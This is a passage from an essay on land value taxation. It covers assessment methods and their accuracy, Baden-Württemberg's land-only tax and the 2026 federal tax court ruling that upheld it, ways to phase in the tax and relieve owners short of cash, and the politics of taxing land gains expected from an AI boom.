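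Empty plots are scarce in built-up areas, and some are empty because they are steep or polluted. The second method relies on a rate of wear that is partly a convention. If houses lose 2% a year, this one is worth $240,000 and its land $360,000. Doucet reports in *Does Georgism Work, Part 3* that Ted Gwartney, a former head of property assessment in British Columbia, prefers to value the land directly and assign the rest of the property's value to the building. Location explains almost all of a site's value, while valuing a building may require someone to inspect its roof and bathrooms.

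Mass appraisal applies one statistical method to every plot at once. A simple version averages nearby land sales and gives the closest ones more weight. Suppose two other empty plots sold for $40 a square foot at 200 metres and $30 at 400 metres. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the estimate is

(4 × $44 + 2 × $40 + 1 × $30) ÷ 7 = $40.86 a square foot

| Method | Land | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest empty plot | $330,000 | $270,000 |
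| Weighted average of three plots | $306,000 | $294,000 |
| Building cost, less 1% a year | $280,000 | $320,000 |
| Building cost, less 2% a year | $360,000 | $240,000 |

The average works well where land values change gradually, but not where a railway line divides an expensive district from a cheap one. Where there are few empty plots, assessors can use regression models that also use house sales. Doucet describes one from Konya in Turkey that used about a hundred features and accounted for about 85% of property values. Its creators did not report its accuracy for land alone.

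### How accurate the values have to be

Assessors test their work by calculating the ratio of official value to sale price for each property sold. The International Association of Assessing Officers' 2013 standard allows an average deviation from the typical ratio of up to 15% for older houses and 25% for vacant land. The American machine-learning model described earlier did well when judged by medians, but medians can match even when many individual values are badly off.

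How much such errors matter depends on the tax rate. With a 1% tax, an owner whose land is overvalued by 25% pays a quarter too much, which is bearable. With a tax of 85% of the rent, the same owner would owe 106% of the rent and would be better off giving the land away. Doucet calculates that a 15% overvaluation would still leave the owner 2.25% of the rent, so the tax would take all of the rent at an overvaluation of about 18%.

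A heavy tax also makes land harder to value, because it lowers the sale prices that assessors rely on. A plot with $10,000 of rent sells for about $43,000 under a 20% tax. If the seller accepts $5,000 less, an assessor who works back from the sale price to the untaxed value will underestimate it by $38,000. This is another good reason to keep the tax well below the full rent, at least until assessors have reliable evidence on rents themselves.

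Assessment errors also tend to hurt owners of cheap homes. Christopher Berry found in *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021) that owners of American homes in the cheapest tenth of their area paid more than twice the effective property tax rate of owners in the most expensive tenth. Part of the gap may not be real, since even a correctly assessed home looks overvalued if it happens to sell for less than it is worth. But assessors who apply a neighbourhood average will overvalue a house beside a busy road and undervalue one with a view.

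Good valuation need not be expensive. British Columbia, which now has about 5 million people, has revalued all its property every year since 1975, and Gwartney ran the valuation service with 690 staff. Doucet cites one cost estimate of €20 per property and another about 25 times higher.

### Baden-Württemberg's land-only tax

The German state of Baden-Württemberg has taxed land without buildings since 1 January 2025. Germany's constitutional court had struck down the old property tax in 2018 because it still relied on values from 1964. Stadt Mannheim (2024) explains the new calculation to its residents:

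tax = area × zone price × state base rate × local multiplier

A local committee of valuers sets the price per square metre for each zone. The base rate is 0.13%, or 0.091% for land used mainly for housing. Mannheim's multiplier is 365%, so a homeowner there pays about 0.33% of the land's value a year. In nearby Karlsruhe, where Stadt Karlsruhe (2024) proposed 270%, a homeowner pays about 0.25%. By the price formula, this takes about 8% of the rent. Because of the housing discount, the bill on an empty plot falls by 30% once the owner builds a home there.

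One owner in Karlsruhe took the valuation to Germany's highest tax court. The Bundesfinanzhof's *Landesgrundsteuergesetz Baden-Württemberg ist nicht verfassungswidrig* (2026) describes a plot 18 metres wide and 63 metres deep, with a two-family house at the front and a garden behind. The zone price was €510 a square metre. The valuers had said that land more than 40 metres from the front was worth only a third of that, but the tax office valued the whole plot at the full price. The owner later commissioned an appraisal, which was lower still.

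| Valuation | Land value | Yearly tax at 270% |
|---|---|---|
| Zone price for the whole plot | €565,000 | €1,388 |
| Garden at a third of the zone price | about €430,000 | €1,057 |
| Owner's appraisal | €361,000 | €887 |

An owner who pays for an appraisal hopes for a low figure, but if this one is right, the official value is 57% too high. At Karlsruhe's tax rate, the overvaluation costs the owner €501 a year. An 85% tax on rent, based on the same official value, would take a third more than the site could earn.

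On 20 May 2026 the court upheld the law. It ruled that a state that must value millions of plots may use one price per zone and ignore features such as gardens or traffic noise. It knew of no more accurate method that would be workable on that scale. A couple in Stuttgart who wanted 7% off because of a noisy road lost for the same reason. The court also accepted that local public services mostly raise the value of land, while a building's value depends mainly on what its owner invested, which is close to George's argument.

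Owners can demand a lower value only if an appraisal they pay for shows that the land is worth over 30% less than the official value. An official value of €565,000 therefore stands unless the land is worth less than €395,500. An owner whose land is worth €400,000 is taxed on 41% more than its actual value and has no remedy. The rule keeps the system cheap to run, but it would be indefensible at the tax rates many land-tax supporters want.

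### What happened to the bills

*Grundsteuerreform 2025* (2025), a survey by the German property owners' association Haus & Grund, found that owners in Baden-Württemberg paid an average of €848, close to the €807 average under the federal model, which counts buildings too. Individual bills changed far more. In the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Grundsteuer in der Stadt Karlsruhe* (2025), a state government reply to an opposition politician, the politician's examples include a house with a large garden whose tax rose from €71 to €1,691. In another example, the tax for owners of terraced houses in a garden suburb rose from €36 to €426, while people across the street, in a different price zone, paid much less. Stadt Karlsruhe (2024) calculated that the tax on one commercial site would fall from €165,939 to €66,085.

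The state's finance minister replied that any reform would have caused large shifts, because land prices had changed so unevenly since 1964. That is a fair defence of some of the increases, but the land-only design added to them. According to Stadt Karlsruhe's *Grundsteuerreform 2025* (2024), the tax would shift considerably from business to housing even with a lower multiplier. Tenants will also bear some of the increase, since German landlords can bill them for the tax.

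By May 2025, owners' objections to valuations in Karlsruhe equalled 29% of the roughly 116,000 valuations sent out. In Stuttgart they had reached 33% by March, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Grundsteuer in der Landeshauptstadt Stuttgart* (2025). Doucet cites an objection rate of 2% as a sign of good valuation and reports a rate below 1% in Australia. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the German objections were on hold until the courts had ruled on the law itself. Of the few that the tax offices had settled, owners won 65% in Karlsruhe and 30% in Stuttgart.

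The reform has at least succeeded in getting a large industrial state to value land separately, by a method its highest tax court accepts. It is too early to tell whether the tax has led to more building, and because it takes only 8% of the rent, the effect may be small. The state also plans to revalue land only every seven years. If an AI boom raised land prices by 10% a year, official values would be just over half of market prices by the end of each cycle.

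### How fast to raise the rate

A government that wants to collect more than 8% of the rent has to decide how quickly to raise the tax. Suppose the authority values the land under the $600,000 house at $300,000. The land's rent is $9,000 a year, the interest rate is 5%, buyers expect growth of 2%, and there is no tax yet. The table compares four ways to introduce a yearly 1% tax, assuming that buyers look ahead. The last column is for someone who has just bought the house with a $540,000 mortgage.

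| How the tax begins | First-year bill | Fall in land price | Recent buyer's stake, originally $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $2,250 | $75,000 | −$15,000 |
| In equal steps over 10 years | $234 | $66,000 | −$6,000 |
| In equal steps over 20 years | $121 | $58,000 | $2,000 |
| Only on gains above 2% a year | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |

Introducing the tax gradually protects an owner's cash much more than their wealth. Phasing it in over ten years cuts the first bill by 90% but the loss in land value by only 12%, because buyers immediately deduct the later payments from what they offer. If buyers are as short-sighted as the Danish evidence suggests they may be, prices will fall more slowly, and people who buy in the meantime will bear some of the loss.

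For a pensioner with the same house, no mortgage and an income of $24,000, the yearly bill matters more. The full tax, if introduced at once, would take 9% of that income. With the twenty-year schedule, the bill would reach only about $1,400 in the tenth year. A landlord who paid $100,000 for the same land decades ago can afford the tax most easily. The landlord would keep $125,000 of the $200,000 gain if the full tax started at once, and all of it if the tax applied only to future gains.

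Taxing only gains above expected growth therefore protects all three owners, including the one who needs protection least. It still collects part of any gain from AI. If rent on the site jumps by 52%, the land's price rises to $417,000 and the owner owes 1% of the extra $117,000, or $1,170 a year. The ordinary 1% tax would raise $3,420 a year, which is also $1,170 more than before the jump. The two taxes differ only in whether the government takes part of the rent that existed beforehand.

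The baseline is the weak point, because officials would have to value every site on the starting date and any mistake would affect the tax for decades. Owners would also want a high starting valuation, since it would reduce their later tax. The owner in Karlsruhe would therefore benefit from the €565,000 valuation.

### Swapping one property tax for another

Most American proposals instead lower the tax on buildings by as much as they raise the tax on land. If the change leaves total revenue and property values the same, and moves the whole tax to land, then

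new bill ÷ old bill = land's share of this property's value ÷ land's share of all taxed property

In a town where land makes up 40% of all property value, the split rate changes bills by taxing land at four times the rate for buildings.

| Land's share of the property's value | Split rate | Land only |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, such as a flat in a tower | −27% | −50% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 50%, such as the $600,000 house | +14% | +25% |
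| 80%, such as a bungalow with a big garden | +55% | +100% |

Whether the pensioner gains or loses now depends on the garden. A landlord who owns a tower gains, while one who owns a car park loses heavily. A recent buyer may gain or lose, but average property prices stay about the same.

### When a land tax is progressive

A tax is progressive if people with higher incomes pay a larger share of their income. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes*, a November 2026 brief from the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), concludes that a land tax can be progressive but needs careful design and may involve trade-offs between groups of taxpayers. It advises communities to check who would pay locally, whether they have enough assessors, and whether zoning allows the denser building the tax is meant to encourage. ITEP also points out that many of the richest Americans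 in Henry George's day held much of their wealth in real estate. Today's AI fortunes are mostly in shares, so a land tax is a less direct way to reach the rich than it was in 1879.

Plummer (2010) compared a land tax with an ordinary property tax that raised the same amount. Bills for single-family homes fell by about 30% on average, whatever the household's income, as the tax moved to other kinds of property. Within housing, the land tax was slightly more progressive. But homes of equal value could get very different bills, and the problem was worst among the cheapest homes. For example, if land makes up 20% of the value of one $100,000 home and 60% of another, the second owner pays three times as much.

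The Center for Land Economics has modelled such a shift for American cities and finds larger savings for poorer areas. In Cincinnati, median bills in the lowest-income neighbourhoods would fall by nearly 17%. In Spokane, the median owner of a single-family home would save about 4%, while taxes on vacant land and surface car parks would more than double. The Center campaigns for the tax, but the result is plausible where downtown land is expensive and homes are modest. The tax can also shift from business to housing, as in Karlsruhe, so a city has to calculate the effect on its own properties. Even where the median bill falls, a poor household with a large garden could pay more.

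### Help for owners who are short of cash

Deferral lets an owner postpone the tax, with interest, until the home changes hands. Suppose the pensioner's tax starts at $2,250 a year and rises by 2% annually. If she deferred all of it for 20 years at 5% interest, the debt would reach about $88,000. The land would be worth $334,000 by then, so the government could expect to recover the debt. The heirs would inherit less but would still get the house and most of the land's value. German cities can also defer the tax, but they typically do so for temporary cash shortages, which doesn't help someone whose income will stay low.

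A circuit breaker is a credit that begins when the bill exceeds a set share of income. At a threshold of 5%, the pensioner would owe $1,200 and receive a credit for the other $1,050. ITEP's *Circuit Breaker Credits* calls such credits the best tools for making property tax affordable. They work well for a poor owner of a cheap home, who has little wealth to borrow against. For a pensioner with a valuable site, part of the benefit goes to the heirs, so deferral seems fairer.

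Exempting the first $100,000 of land under every owner-occupied home would be simpler and more popular. The United States has about 87 million such homes, so on the cautious estimate of land value, the exemption could remove up to a quarter of the tax base. Much of the relief would go to people who don't need it.

The government could also compensate owners for the fall in land prices. But that fall equals the present value of the expected tax, so full compensation would use up all the expected revenue. The government would keep only its share of any unexpected rise in rent, much as it would under the tax on gains alone. Limited compensation for recent buyers with large mortgages would cost far less.

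Supporters often say that a pensioner who moves out because of the tax frees a home for a family. *Low property taxes freeze the youth out of the economy* (Miller, 2026) describes a working paper which finds that property taxes shift home ownership from older to younger people, partly because lower prices mean smaller deposits. This is a real benefit, but elderly voters who face a move are unlikely to appreciate it.

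### Canberra, Kauai and two new American laws

The longest planned transition is in Canberra, where the Australian Capital Territory began a twenty-year programme in 2012 to replace stamp duty with higher yearly rates based on unimproved land value. An overnight switch would have been unfair to recent buyers, because someone who had just paid $20,000 in duty would also have faced the higher yearly tax meant to replace it. The slow transition shrinks this double payment and lets voters see one tax fall as the other rises.

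The opposition warned at the 2012 election that rates would triple, but Labor stayed in office after that election and the next three. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, so this shows only that a government can survive such a reform. Fourteen years into the reform, buyers in Canberra still pay some stamp duty.

The Hawaiian island of Kauai had less success with taxing land and buildings at different rates. Tax bills rose with land values, and the Niskanen Center's *Aloha to land value taxation and aloha to tax revolts* describes how the council responded in 2005 by cutting the rate on land but not on buildings. This favoured sprawl over denser building, which is the opposite of what a land tax is meant to do. Nearly a decade later, the island returned to a single rate. Pittsburgh abandoned its split rate in 2001, after a reassessment had sharply raised many owners' land values.

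Many American councils avoid such revolts by deciding how much revenue they need and then setting the rate to match. If all land doubles in value, they halve the rate and the average bill stays the same. But a tax run this way would never collect the gains from an AI boom. To collect them, a government has to let bills rise with land values, as they did on Kauai, and persuade owners to accept the increases.

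The Virginia and Kentucky laws of April 2026 leave that decision to local politicians, so nobody's tax bill changes until a council acts. ITEP says Pennsylvania is the only other state that allows split rates. Campaigners are working on a bill in Washington State. According to ITEP, the recent interest is more about how cities use land than how much money the tax could raise, so these laws are not yet a response to AI.

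National leaders have been cautious. Doucet counts Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, and Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, as supporters of a land tax, but adds that it is not yet clear how ambitious either government will be. During the 2022 election campaign, Lee proposed a land tax to fund a basic income, then promised not to introduce it if the public was opposed. South Korea's land minister has recently emphasized building more homes.

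### Passing the tax before land prices rise

Lee's retreat illustrates the main political objection. About two-thirds of American households own their home, and a land tax lowers the value of those homes the day it becomes law. The benefits arrive later and depend on what future governments do with the money.

Equal cash payments could win over some owners. On the cautious estimate, the further 1% tax would cost owners about 0.6% of today's land value each year, after allowing for lower existing property taxes, and would fund a yearly payment of $760 to each adult. A couple whose land is now worth less than about $253,000 would receive more than they pay. But the land of a couple at that limit would also fall in price by $51,000, and they may well give that loss more weight than a promised $1,520 a year.

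The best political argument for acting early is that people mind less about losing a gain they have not yet made. If land prices double before the tax is introduced, new owners will have borrowed to pay those prices, and the tax would ruin some of them. Norway introduced its wind-power tax early for a similar reason. A tax on future gains best avoids this problem, because hardly anyone loses when it passes. It is already late in San Francisco, where anyone who bought during the boom has paid for part of the expected gain.

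A tax that passes easily can still be easy to repeal. Once bills start to rise, owners have a lot to gain from abolishing it. In the example with the ordinary 1% tax, repeal would raise the price of the land from $225,000 to $300,000, a windfall of a third even for people who had bought at the lower price. Paying the revenue out in cash gives other voters a reason to defend the tax, though Alaska's politicians have cut the state's dividend despite its popularity. A tax on gains alone would raise very little in its first years, so it would have few defenders until land prices had risen a long way.
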